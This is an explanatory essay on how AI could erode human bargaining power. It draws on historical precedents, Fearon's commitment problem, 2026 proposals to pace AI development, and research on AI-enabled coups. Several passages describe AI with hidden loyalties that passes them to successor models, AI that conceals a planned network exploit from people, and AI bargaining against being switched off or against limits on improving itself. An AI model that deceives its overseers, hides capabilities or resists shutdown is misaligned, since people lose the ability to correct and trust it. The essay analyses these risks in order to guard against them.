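A pause could also last longer than 60 years. Allen describes a second one, in which the average income of American employees has barely risen since 1973 even though output per worker has kept growing. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative adds that automation since 1980 has reduced the real wages of the workers it affected.

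### The landed aristocracy

Beren Millidge uses Britain's landowners as a precedent for humanity losing its economic power. When the Industrial Revolution began, they held most of the country's wealth and controlled Parliament.

Allen's figures show that real rents rose slowly from 1760 until the late nineteenth century, so landowners as a group did not become poorer. But they also show that land's share of national income fell from about a fifth in the late eighteenth century to no more than about a tenth by the middle of the nineteenth.

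The difference in growth rates explains why a head start was not enough. The return on capital rose from nearly 10 per cent to over 20. Suppose a landowner has £100,000 in land that gains half a per cent in value each year, and a mill owner has £10,000, earns 20 per cent a year on it and reinvests half the profit. The mill owner will be richer than the landowner within 26 years.

Some landowners bought into industry, but it was not easy. Most profits before 1860 went to unincorporated businesses, whose owners ran them and financed them largely from their own earnings. Railways were the main business corporations until the middle of the century, so landowners could buy railway shares but could not invest across the whole cotton industry in the same way.

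Land had also been a chokepoint, because people could not eat without it. Landowners used their political power to protect that position through the Corn Laws, which Parliament repealed in 1846. After 1870, cheap American grain lowered the price of wheat and made British farmland easier to replace. Families who owned coalfields or parts of central London did much better than those who owned only wheat fields.

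Landowners kept their political power longer than their economic power. The House of Lords could veto most laws until 1911, more than half a century after the repeal of the Corn Laws. This gave landowners time to adapt but did not restore their position.

The aristocracy's decline is good evidence for Millidge's claim that existing owners can miss out on new kinds of wealth. It is weaker evidence about machines, because those who overtook the landowners were also human.

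### Oil and democracy

An oil state can fund itself without most of its citizens' work, which makes it the closest existing parallel to the governments that *The Intelligence Curse* warns about.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared each country's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with its oil exports as a percentage of GDP five years earlier, controlling for income, previous democracy score, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD group of rich countries, and the year. He estimated that a country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points because of its oil.

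Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. Ross points out that farming employs more people for the same value of exports and sends less of the money directly to the state. This comparison supports the claim about being needed better than the oil result alone does, because it suggests that export wealth harms democracy mainly when few people are needed to produce it.

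Ross also looked for the mechanism. Governments that raised more of their revenue from personal and company taxes tended to be more democratic a year later. Once he allowed for these taxes, oil's estimated effect fell by 17 per cent, so a lack of taxation might explain a small part of it. The link between taxes and democracy faded when he looked two or three years ahead. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, which may have helped them suppress opposition.

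The damage was greater in poorer countries. In Ross's model, a country of 20 million people with an income of $800 a head loses 0.93 points from its democracy score within five years of finding oil worth $10 billion a year. With an income of $8,000 a head, it loses only 0.16 points. Large oil discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Countries differ in many ways that such a calculation can miss. Saudi Arabia might be a monarchy for reasons that have nothing to do with oil. One remedy is to compare each country only with its own past. Ross acknowledged in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer significant in that comparison. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made the same comparison with data going back to 1800 and found no resource curse. They examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources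 and concluded that 45 had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and made two objections. First, many of the 53 resource-rich countries had become more democratic, but countries without oil had moved much further. Second, the long period hid a change. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democracies at almost the same rate, but after 1980, those without it did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. They found a strong effect after 1980 even when they compared each country with its own past.

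They attribute the change to who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or negotiated better terms, which gave rulers a large income that did not depend on taxpayers. If they are right, the danger from AI depends on who receives its profits as well as on how large those profits are. A government that let AI companies keep their profits would still rely on taxpayers, but would face much richer companies.

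Even after 1980, the effect was not universal. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that oil-rich countries in Latin America were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to democratise if they had oil. One possible reason is that oil money lets a government help the poor without taxing the rich, who then have less to fear from elections. AI revenue could conceivably do the same.

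In his later review, summarised in Climate Diplomacy's *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross says that oil makes authoritarian regimes more durable. This claim is narrower and better supported than the claim that oil destroys democracies.

### Working horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers with horses in the early 1980s, and others have repeated the comparison since. For most of the nineteenth century, the spread of engines increased the number of horses. Railways replaced horses on long journeys but created more work for them carting goods to and from stations. The United States had about four million horses and mules in 1840 and about 25 million by 1920.

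Cars, lorries and tractors then did the remaining work more cheaply. By 1960 only about three million were left, so the number had halved roughly every 13 years. Nobody could have predicted the fall from the long rise before it, and the same is true of the weavers' wages and the wages in Korinek and Suh's model.

Unlike people, horses could not protect themselves by voting, owning shares in the companies that made tractors, or going on strike. Their owners decided how many to breed, and the number of horses fell mostly because farmers did not replace those that died or went to slaughter. Horses also could not retrain, whereas someone who lost a job driving a cart could learn to drive a lorry.

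Several million horses live in the United States today, most of them kept for sport and recreation. Their numbers depend on what people enjoy and can afford, so they are an example of a group that survives because a stronger party likes it. The precedent is uncomfortable because horses have no say in the terms on which they are kept.

### How far the cases support the claim

| Case | Who gained | Dependence or tool | Duration | Did the shift reverse? |
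|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The few states that could build them | A weapon too costly for anyone else | Since 1945 | Partly: colonies still won independence, and the Soviet Union collapsed |
| Mass armies | Ordinary men, possibly including their right to vote | States needed millions of soldiers | About 1859 to 1970 | Armies shrank, but the rights mostly survived |
| British industrialisation | Factory owners first, workers later | Machines replaced some workers, then growth required more of them | About 60 years of slow wage growth | Yes for workers in general, rarely for handloom weavers |
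| Landed aristocracy | Industrialists, and later workers | Industry earned more than land, and imports replaced British grain | About a century | No |
| Oil states | Rulers | Oil income replaced taxes | Since about 1980 | Not in most of them |
| Working horses | Owners of engines | Engines replaced muscle | About 40 years | No, although people keep several million for pleasure |

In most of these cases, it mattered whether people were needed. The oil evidence supports this claim best, because crops that required many workers did not have the same effect as oil, and because the effect appeared when rulers began to receive the oil money. The claim about costly tools has weaker support. The nuclear bomb was the most expensive weapon in history, but it gave its owners little control over the people they ruled.

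The cases give less support to the idea that people lose their rights as soon as they lose their usefulness. People kept the vote after armies stopped conscripting them, and the House of Lords kept its veto long after the landowners' economic decline began. Rich democracies that found oil remained democracies. Institutions can evidently outlive the conditions that produced them by decades or more.

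But in every human case, the people who lost one role had another. The conscripts had jobs, the weavers' children could work on the railways, and even Norway's oil-funded state taxes its workers. Only horses were replaced in nearly everything people used them for, and they had no rights to fall back on. AI could create a situation with no historical example, in which people have votes and property but nobody needs their work.

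The sample is also small and far from random, since people remember these cases partly because the changes were so large. Three of them overlap in nineteenth-century Britain, where railways helped to enlarge armies, raise wages and bring in the grain that ruined wheat farmers, so they are not three independent tests.

The slow pace of the changes may have mattered as much as their direction. British workers had two generations to form unions and win the vote, and landowners had most of a century to move their money. If AI replaced most human work within 20 years, people would have to build comparable protections in far less time, while their bargaining position weakened each year.

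## Judging whether agreements hold as one side grows stronger

People could use the bargaining power they have now to secure protections for later, but those protections are worth little if the other side can drop them once it is stronger. Political scientists have studied this problem mainly in relations between states. Their work suggests that a changing balance of power can cause conflict where a lopsided but steady one would not.

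### Power transition theory

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in his textbook *World Politics* (1958). He thought an even balance of power made war more likely, contrary to the common assumption that it keeps the peace. In his view, peace is safest when the countries that benefit from the existing order are much stronger than those that don't. The risk of war grows when a dissatisfied country catches up with the leading one. A rising country that is content with the order has little reason to fight.

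Critics point out that nearly all the cases come from Europe after the 1820s, and that supporters of the theory have seldom shown that leaders went to war for the reasons it gives. The theory also doesn't explain why the two sides fight instead of settling. War destroys things they could have shared, so both would do better to agree on whatever division they expect the war to produce.

### The commitment problem

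James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational sides might go to war. They may disagree about who would win, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. The second reason, called the commitment problem, can arise even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants.

Suppose two sides have one unit of resources to divide now and another later. A fight now would settle both divisions, and any fight costs each side 0.2. The declining side would win with probability 0.7 now, but only 0.1 later. As in Fearon's model, the rising side proposes the terms. For the declining side, fighting now is worth

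0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2

If the declining side keeps the peace, it can get at most all of the first unit. Fighting later would be worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 to it, so it would then accept any terms, and the stronger side would not have to concede anything. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.0 to the declining side, which is less than fighting now is worth, so it fights now. The rising side gets 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4.

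A binding promise changes the result. If the rising side gives up the first unit and commits itself to hand over 0.4 of the second, the declining side gets 1.4 and the rising side gets 0.6, and both do better than by fighting. Any binding promise between 0.2 and 0.6 of the second unit would work. Without someone to enforce the promise, the rising side would have no reason to keep it, and the declining side would know that.

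The imbalance alone does not cause the fight. If the first side's chance of winning stayed at 0.7, a later fight would be worth 0.5 to it, so the other side would have to concede at least that much. Peace could be worth up to 1.5 to the first side, more than the 1.2 it would expect from fighting now. If its chance were 0.1 throughout, fighting now would be worth nothing and it would accept any offer. That peace would be stable but might be miserable for the weaker side.

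Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect the other side to attack. In 1914, for example, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but once it was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy. Plainly, nothing could have held Russia to that promise, so it was not worth making. Fearon does not think this fear caused the First World War by itself, but it may have made German leaders more willing to risk war.

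The political scientist Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general condition for bargaining to fail. Let R₁ be what the rising side could secure by fighting now, R₂ what it could secure by fighting later, and D₁ what the declining side could secure by fighting now. With two units at stake and no discount for delay, the two sides are bound to fight if

R₂ − R₁ > 2 − (R₁ + D₁)

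The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is what both would save by not fighting. In the example, R₁ is 0.4, R₂ is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and D₁ is 1.2. The shift is 0.3 and the saving is 0.4, so a fight is not inevitable. It happens because the rising side sets the later terms. If the declining side could set them, the rising side would concede up to 0.3 to avoid a fight, and peace could be worth 1.3 to the declining side. A lasting right to propose terms can therefore partly replace a binding promise. But if each side lost only 0.1 by fighting, the saving would fall to 0.2, and they would fight whoever set the terms.

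Powell applies the condition to wars between states, civil wars, coups and politicians who shield a policy from their opponents. It could also apply to a government and the owners of AI. If officials expect AI companies to become too strong to regulate, they may nationalise the companies now, even if both sides would prefer mild rules that the companies would keep obeying.

The rising side can sometimes avoid a fight by limiting its own strength. If it held back enough to leave the declining side a later chance of 0.5, peace could be worth up to 1.3 to the declining side. The rising side could then keep about 0.8, twice what it would get by fighting. But a concession can make matters worse if it gives the other side more power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because its leaders thought he would use them to press for more, and the Winter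 War followed.

Scholars disagree about how often the commitment problem matters. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) object that economic shifts large and rapid enough to set off a preventive war are exceedingly rare. AI could be an exception because its measured capabilities are growing so fast, but a tenfold rise in time horizons does not imply the same rise in the chance of winning a conflict.

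### Bargaining with AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI systems that have roughly human-level power, can plan strategically and have goals that conflict with people's. He leaves out much stronger systems because they would have no need to bargain with people.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect power to shift towards AI. More data and computing make models predictably better, some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and AI can help to improve AI. He thinks sudden jumps are among the most dangerous changes, because two sides can often adjust their bargain when power shifts gradually. He also says that disputes over whether AI may improve itself, and over whether people may switch it off, resemble the one over the Finnish islands. Any compromise on either AI dispute would change the balance of power and so weaken one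 side in the next negotiation.

The difficulty of measuring AI's capability adds to the danger if it leads the two sides to different estimates. Suppose people think they would win a conflict with probability 0.8, while the AI thinks it would win with probability 0.7. If a fight would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, people expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 from fighting and the AI expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Together they expect 1.2 times what is at stake, so no bargain can satisfy both. If they agreed on the odds, they would together expect only 0.8 of it, which would leave room for a deal.

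Goldstein sees several reasons for such a disagreement. No one can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war against people, and there has never been such a war to learn from. The two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People may also assume that AI will never be more than a docile tool and see no need to bargain.

Either side might want to correct the other's mistake but be unable to do so safely. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. According to Fearon, Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but revealing how it planned to win would have made winning harder. An AI that planned to exploit a flaw in a computer network would have the same reason to keep quiet,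 since people could repair the flaw if they knew about it.

Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capability, limits on how fast it grows and a ban on AI improving AI. The tests would help with disagreements about how strong each side is, and the limits would make the shift in power smaller. But the limits are also agreements, and they need an enforcer that AI cannot overpower or persuade.

### Legal rights for AI

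Like Barnett, the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts and own property. People and AIs could then both gain from repeated trade, and both would have something to lose from a fight.

Suppose an AI expects to trade with people for 20 years and gains five units a year from doing so, but could seize 60 units by breaking the relationship. Trading would bring it 100 units, so it has a reason to continue. If the AI learns to do most of the work itself and trade becomes worth only one unit a year, trading would bring it just 20 units, and it would gain more by seizing the 60. Courts could restore the incentive to trade with a penalty of more than 40 units, but only if they could still collect it.

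Salib and Goldstein recognise this limit. As Mohseni notes, their argument does not cover the most capable AIs, which might have no use for people and nothing to fear from attacking them. Legal rights could therefore keep the peace while people and AIs are useful to each other, but the proposal does not explain what would keep it afterwards. The rights might even make AIs independent of people sooner, if AIs used their property to buy the computing and robots they need. AIs would also have little reason to rely on the rights if people could cancel them at will.

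### When to halt development

Mohseni's model of how dependence affects a bargain also covers the decision to halt AI development. People first reach a deal with AI, then choose whether to let it become more capable and independent. If they halt development, they keep the current deal; otherwise, the two sides bargain again from their new positions.

People halt AI development if they expect the new deal to leave them worse off. Suppose their payoff is 0.8 now. A more capable AI could give them 0.9 and still be better off itself, but people expect it to offer only 0.5 once it is stronger, so they halt development and both sides miss the gain. If the AI could commit to 0.9 beforehand, people would let development continue. Halts would then happen only where no later deal could make one side better off without harming the other.

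Enough alignment, the weight AI gives to people's welfare, could make the promise unnecessary. Consider a fully independent AI with all the bargaining power, in a world where resources are ten times as productive in human hands as before. If κ is the AI's capability and h is people's current payoff, they should let development continue only if alignment is at least

κ / (κ + 10(1 − h))

For a capability of 10, this is 0.83 when people's payoff is 0.8, and 0.91 when it is 0.9. People with a good deal have more to lose by continuing, so they should demand more alignment. Moderate alignment can therefore make a halt more likely, because it improves the deal people have now but may not be enough to guarantee a good one later.

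In the model, people act together and a halt always works, but in practice they would have to stop every developer that could carry on. Mohseni recommends creating ways to bind AI while people can still halt its development, because an agreement made later would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. These would also have to hold against an AI that may become cleverer than whoever enforces them. A rule that requires a halt based on capability alone rewards AI systems and their owners for hiding capability.

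### Attempts to act early in 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their employers included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among those who signed (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By the next day the letter had more than 1,200 signatures. The signatories asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

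The letter commits nobody to slowing down. The case for the letter is that enforcement takes time to build. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi argues that without groundwork, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. The post also quotes OpenAI as saying that the world may at some point need to pace AI's progress, and that the company hopes to contribute to work led by the American government.

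The companies could slow down without waiting for the government, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why that is hard. Each may prefer that all of them slow down, yet each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. According to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), Amodei nevertheless disclosed a training delay at Anthropic in November. On Fearon's account of signals, a sacrifice is informative because a less committed party would be unwilling to make it. The delay is therefore some evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but it does not oblige the company to delay again.

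Amodei had called for slower progress in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation that would require companies to go beyond voluntary measures. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) summarises the plan: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new model to help develop the next. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. The rules would cover all frontier AI companies, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Leaders of other companies also called for limits that week, but they did not necessarily support this plan.

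A fixed wait has the most effect when progress is fastest. In the earlier example, a laboratory that halves its development time with each generation of models completes four generations in just over 11 months. Three waits of 90 days would add about nine months, for a total of about 20. However quickly AI learned to do research, the laboratory could not complete more than about four cycles a year. The real delay might be shorter, because staff and older models could keep working during the wait. The wait also doesn't limit how much stronger each generation is, so it gives a government more time to respond to a shift in power but doesn't reduce the size of the shift.

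### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticized Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, which occurs when an industry gets its regulators to serve its own interests. In September he had said that the laboratories should slow down by themselves, and that product liability should discipline them instead of an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

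Others share the suspicion but want more regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture.

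It is more useful to work out whom a company's proposal would burden than to examine the company's motives, which do not settle whether the proposal is good. An audit that costs $20 million takes 0.2 per cent of a $10 billion budget but 10 per cent of a $200 million one, so a rule that applied to every developer would favour the largest. Exempting small developers would reduce that advantage. The wait would most hurt a company whose new model would be a great help in building the next. If all its rivals have to wait as long, however, the leader may keep its lead.

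### Whether enforcement would survive

| Measure | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The July letter | Nobody | Nobody yet | AI may advance before the tools are ready |
| Anthropic's own delay | Anthropic | Anthropic | Rivals that do not slow down |
| Amodei's November plan | Frontier AI companies, if Congress passes it | Auditors, evaluators and the government | Repeal, or regulators who depend on the companies |
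| Product liability | Companies that sell AI products | Courts, usually after someone is harmed | Damages that are small beside the companies' revenue |

Courts already exist to enforce liability, and strict liability rules start in the European Union on 9 December 2026. But liability works best when an identifiable product injures someone who can sue. It is a weaker restraint on a model that a company uses only to build its successor, and compensation cannot undo a loss of control.

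The November plan would act earlier, but a law is less binding than the promise in the two-period example. Powell says one reason bargains fail is that one Congress cannot bind another. If AI companies become richer and pay a larger share of taxes, they will be better able to get the law repealed. A law might still last if many voters and officials would resist its repeal, and removing a requirement already in force is usually harder than blocking a proposed one.

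Enforcement can also fail while the law remains in place. An inspector who can understand a company's model only with the help of that model may approve whatever the company wants. Regulators would be harder to mislead if they had their own experts and computing. They could also enforce an order to stop training more reliably if they could cut off a data centre's electricity without the owner's cooperation. These arrangements would have to be ready before the companies became strong enough to refuse them.

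American law would not bind developers in China. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind, so an American company delayed by a full 90 days could lose almost its whole lead. A treaty could make both countries wait, but they would face the commitment problem themselves. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this problem contributes to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. A treaty would reduce that risk only if each country could detect cheating early enough to respond before the other pulled ahead.

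## Judging whether a small group could take control

A law that restrains the owners of AI works only while enough people are willing to enforce it. In an AI-enabled coup, a few people would use AI to take power without everyone else's cooperation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought, that a very small group, or even one person, could take power this way in an established democracy. Such a coup would be quick, unlike the slow loss of influence that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

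### Why seizing power takes many people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to carry out orders, civil servants to run the government and a large workforce to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn somebody. Davidson and colleagues point out that this dependence spreads power through society.

Suppose a plot needs 10,000 soldiers, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about one in 22,000. If AI lets ten people carry out the same plot, and each is as likely to expose it as each soldier was, the chance that nobody does is 99 per cent.

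Human soldiers watch what other soldiers do. Rose Hadshar's 80,000 Hours article *Extreme power concentration* notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene. Those plotters still needed many armed people to stand aside. It is reassuring that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but that record comes from a time when every plot depended on people.

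Lawful projects also depend on many willing helpers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours in December 2025, Hadshar said that this dependence limits how extreme any project can be. Hiring people is also slow, because they have particular skills, refuse some jobs and are hard to coordinate in large numbers. An owner of AI can add labour by running more copies, as long as they have enough computing power.

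Each of 10,000 soldiers can decide whether to obey an illegal order, but copies of one AI model will probably all obey or all refuse. If they refuse, a group trying to seize power may have no force at all. If AI replaces people, much therefore depends on how developers train a few models and who can change that training.

### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

The most direct way to avoid needing people's consent is to replace them with AI. Davidson and colleagues call AI systems "singularly loyal" if they serve one person, such as a head of state. They worry most about such systems in the armed forces. A head of state could press for military AI that puts the leader's orders first, whatever the law nominally requires, and the armed forces could rush it into use without adequate safeguards because of rivalry with another country. In civilian offices, loyal AI could make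 it easier to watch opponents, censor the press and spread propaganda.

Strikes would achieve little after a coup if AI could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could also use AI to replace the supporters who had helped, and could not credibly promise to keep them. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, and here it protects the public because it gives a general or minister a selfish reason to refuse to join the coup.

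Hidden loyalties would be harder to notice. An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve the law and the public while advancing the interests of one person or a small group. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects pose a greater risk here than officials or foreign governments. AI increasingly helps to build its successors, so a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on to them. Human staff might notice, unless the chief executive had already replaced them with loyal AI.

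A group with exclusive access to the strongest AI might be able to take control without corrupting anyone else's systems. Senior people in a company or government could keep for themselves a system far better than any other at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computers, and use it to build up their power until they could stage a coup. According to 80,000 Hours, companies already use some models they have not released to the public.

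Davidson and colleagues recommend enforceable rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing the strongest systems among several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one independent supplier. If each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of being disloyal, independent of the other, using two instead of one lowers the chance that every supplier is disloyal from 10 to 1 per cent, but raises the chance that at least one is disloyal from 10 to 19 per cent. The government is safer only if the loyal systems could stop the disloyal ones.

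Solving alignment would not remove any of these risks. In the forum post announcing their work, Davidson and colleagues (2025) compare a coup with a takeover by AI itself. In a takeover, superhuman AI turns out to be misaligned and seizes power for itself, whereas in a coup, AI seizes power for the small group that controls it. Better control of AI makes a takeover less likely, but a coup requires AI that does what its controllers want.

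### Control without a coup

Hadshar thinks a small group could also gain control without any single seizure of power. Great wealth could let its owners influence governments or bypass them. People might also become unable to understand what is happening, because events move too fast or powerful people deliberately confuse them. She expects these processes to reinforce one another, although the experts 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which matters most.

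Her article illustrates this with a fictional company, Apex AI, whose systems match human researchers in 2029. The American government, fearing China, puts all the country's AI development under one council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. In 2032 the president proposes to block an Apex merger, but the council's economic models predict that this would cause a collapse and put China ahead, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives of Apex and the company it wanted to merge with are able to seize the council openly but don't need to.

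In Lukes's terms, most of the executives' power would come from controlling the agenda and shaping beliefs, so nobody could name the day they took over. The story depends on nearly everyone getting advice from the same two companies, and on no outside system being good enough to detect the bias. If the president could have asked a third, equally capable model about the merger, the plan might have failed.

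### How large a lead a company would need

In June 2026 the leading companies were too evenly matched for any of them to dominate in this way. Cotra (2026) observed in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for about two years. She expects police forces and armies to need AI to defend people against other AI, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. As long as several companies sell systems of similar quality, a government can use one company's system to check another's.

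A lead of a few months could matter much more if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose one company is three months ahead. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, its best model has a horizon 1.8 times as long as its rival's. If they double every month, the ratio is 8, and if they double every two weeks, it is about 90. The ratio can grow this way even if the rival speeds up in the same way three months later.

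Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company that has such a lead around the time AI matches human researchers will soon have AI vastly more powerful than its competitors'. The government might then have to rely on the company's AI to protect it from that same AI. If the AI were loyal to the chief executive, Cotra writes, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the government. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

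A ratio of time horizons cannot show who would win such a conflict. A rival three months behind reaches any fixed level of ability three months after the leader. If a new weapon takes a year to build, the rival can start building its own long before the leader has finished. The leader would have to act within three months, use AI to build much faster, or stop the rival from catching up.

More computing power could also give one company an advantage over another whose models are equally good. In an essay for Forethought, James Tillman describes models whose answers keep improving when their owner uses far more computing power on a task than was used on almost any task in training. If using 100 or 10,000 times as much helps, the company with the most chips can get much better answers to the questions it cares about most. Tillman expects this to change the race between AI companies and to make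 it harder for evaluators to rule out dangerous abilities. An outside tester with a small computing budget could miss what the owner can do with the model.

Cotra thinks one possible response, keeping several companies level with each other, is hard to arrange, and that a tighter race leaves less time for safety work. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell access to any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Someone independent would need to check that companies follow both rules. The first rule would narrow the gap in access, but customers would still lack the owner's computing power, and some might buy access to dangerous capabilities.

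A reader, Linch, commented that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch could then control what values developers give AI and which models they release. Linch saw this as a separate danger.

### The 23 per cent estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. This assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. The essay, whose author is pseudonymous, also appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November.

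nonplus attributes most of the 23 percentage points to routes that include a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies in AI, and the head of a democratic government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 percentage points. The main obstacle to those routes is the company's own government, which is well placed to notice the threat and strong enough to end it.

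In the two largest routes to control, the group starts with the power of a state. An autocrat already has that power, so the difficulty is getting ahead in AI. Chinese companies, for example, held only about a twentieth of the world's AI computing power by Epoch AI's count. A democratic leader who works with an AI company has both the state's force and the company's technology. Resistance would have to come from courts, legislators, voters, rival companies or the partners' own staff, though the partners might also turn on each other.

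The estimate is easy to misread because of its two conditions. Suppose someone gives superintelligence this century a 70 per cent chance, and gives alignment a 60 per cent chance if superintelligence arrives. They should then put the overall chance at

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.23 ≈ 0.10

plus whatever chance they give to a small group taking control in other circumstances. The threshold of 25 people matters too. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* uses a wider definition, which covers any small group that severely disempowers most people in an entrenched way. A ruling party committee of 300 might qualify under that definition but would not count towards the 23 per cent.

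Most of the inputs are personal judgements. The writer gave wide ranges, based on gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. Dividing a large question into smaller ones helps readers find where they disagree, but it adds no evidence. Such judgements can also change greatly with the wording of the question. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50 per cent chance of it automating all occupations only by 2116. Forethought also published the report on coups and employs Hadshar, so agreement between these works is not independent confirmation.

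An invented chain of probabilities for the company route shows how much the overall estimate can depend on one number. Each probability assumes that the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| One company pulls far ahead of all its rivals | 0.5 |
| A few of its leaders can direct its AI without anyone else's consent | 0.8 |
| They try to take control | 0.5 |
| No government stops them | 0.4 |
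| **All four** | **0.08** |

If the chance that no government stops them were 0.1, the product would be 0.02, and if it were 0.8, 0.16. With the other 15 points of the estimate unchanged, the total would range from 17 to 31 per cent. Small errors also compound, so raising all four numbers by a fifth doubles the product to about 0.17, and lowering them all by a fifth reduces it to 0.03.

It is also easy to forget that one step changes the odds of another. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, one company pulls far ahead with probability 0.9, and governments fail to stop it with probability 0.7. If it is slow, both probabilities are 0.1. The averages are 0.5 and 0.4, the numbers in the table, and multiplying them gives 0.2. But the true chance of both is

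(0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.32

because the two tend to happen together. The whole chain then comes to 13 per cent instead of 8.

### Governments, rivals and physical means

A government can arrest executives, seize data centres or cut off their electricity if officials know what is happening and are willing to act. 80,000 Hours adds that almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful today. However, formal oversight in the United States is weak. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. Officials may learn about a company in other ways, but they have no guarantee of seeing its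 strongest systems.

Stopping a company from taking control can also make it easier for someone else to do so. If nationalisation cut the risk from the company routes from 8 percentage points to 2 but added 6 to the risk from the routes through a head of government, the total risk would stay at 23 per cent.

Rivals may prevent any one company from getting far enough ahead to take control. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI might not speed up its own development very much, or that the acceleration might slow and let others catch up. Competition could also give the public increasingly capable models, though few people have the computing power to run them at scale. Competition among companies offers less protection against a head of government, who may be able to command every company in the country. It could even help a small group take control if the rival that catches up and overtakes the leader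 is an autocracy.

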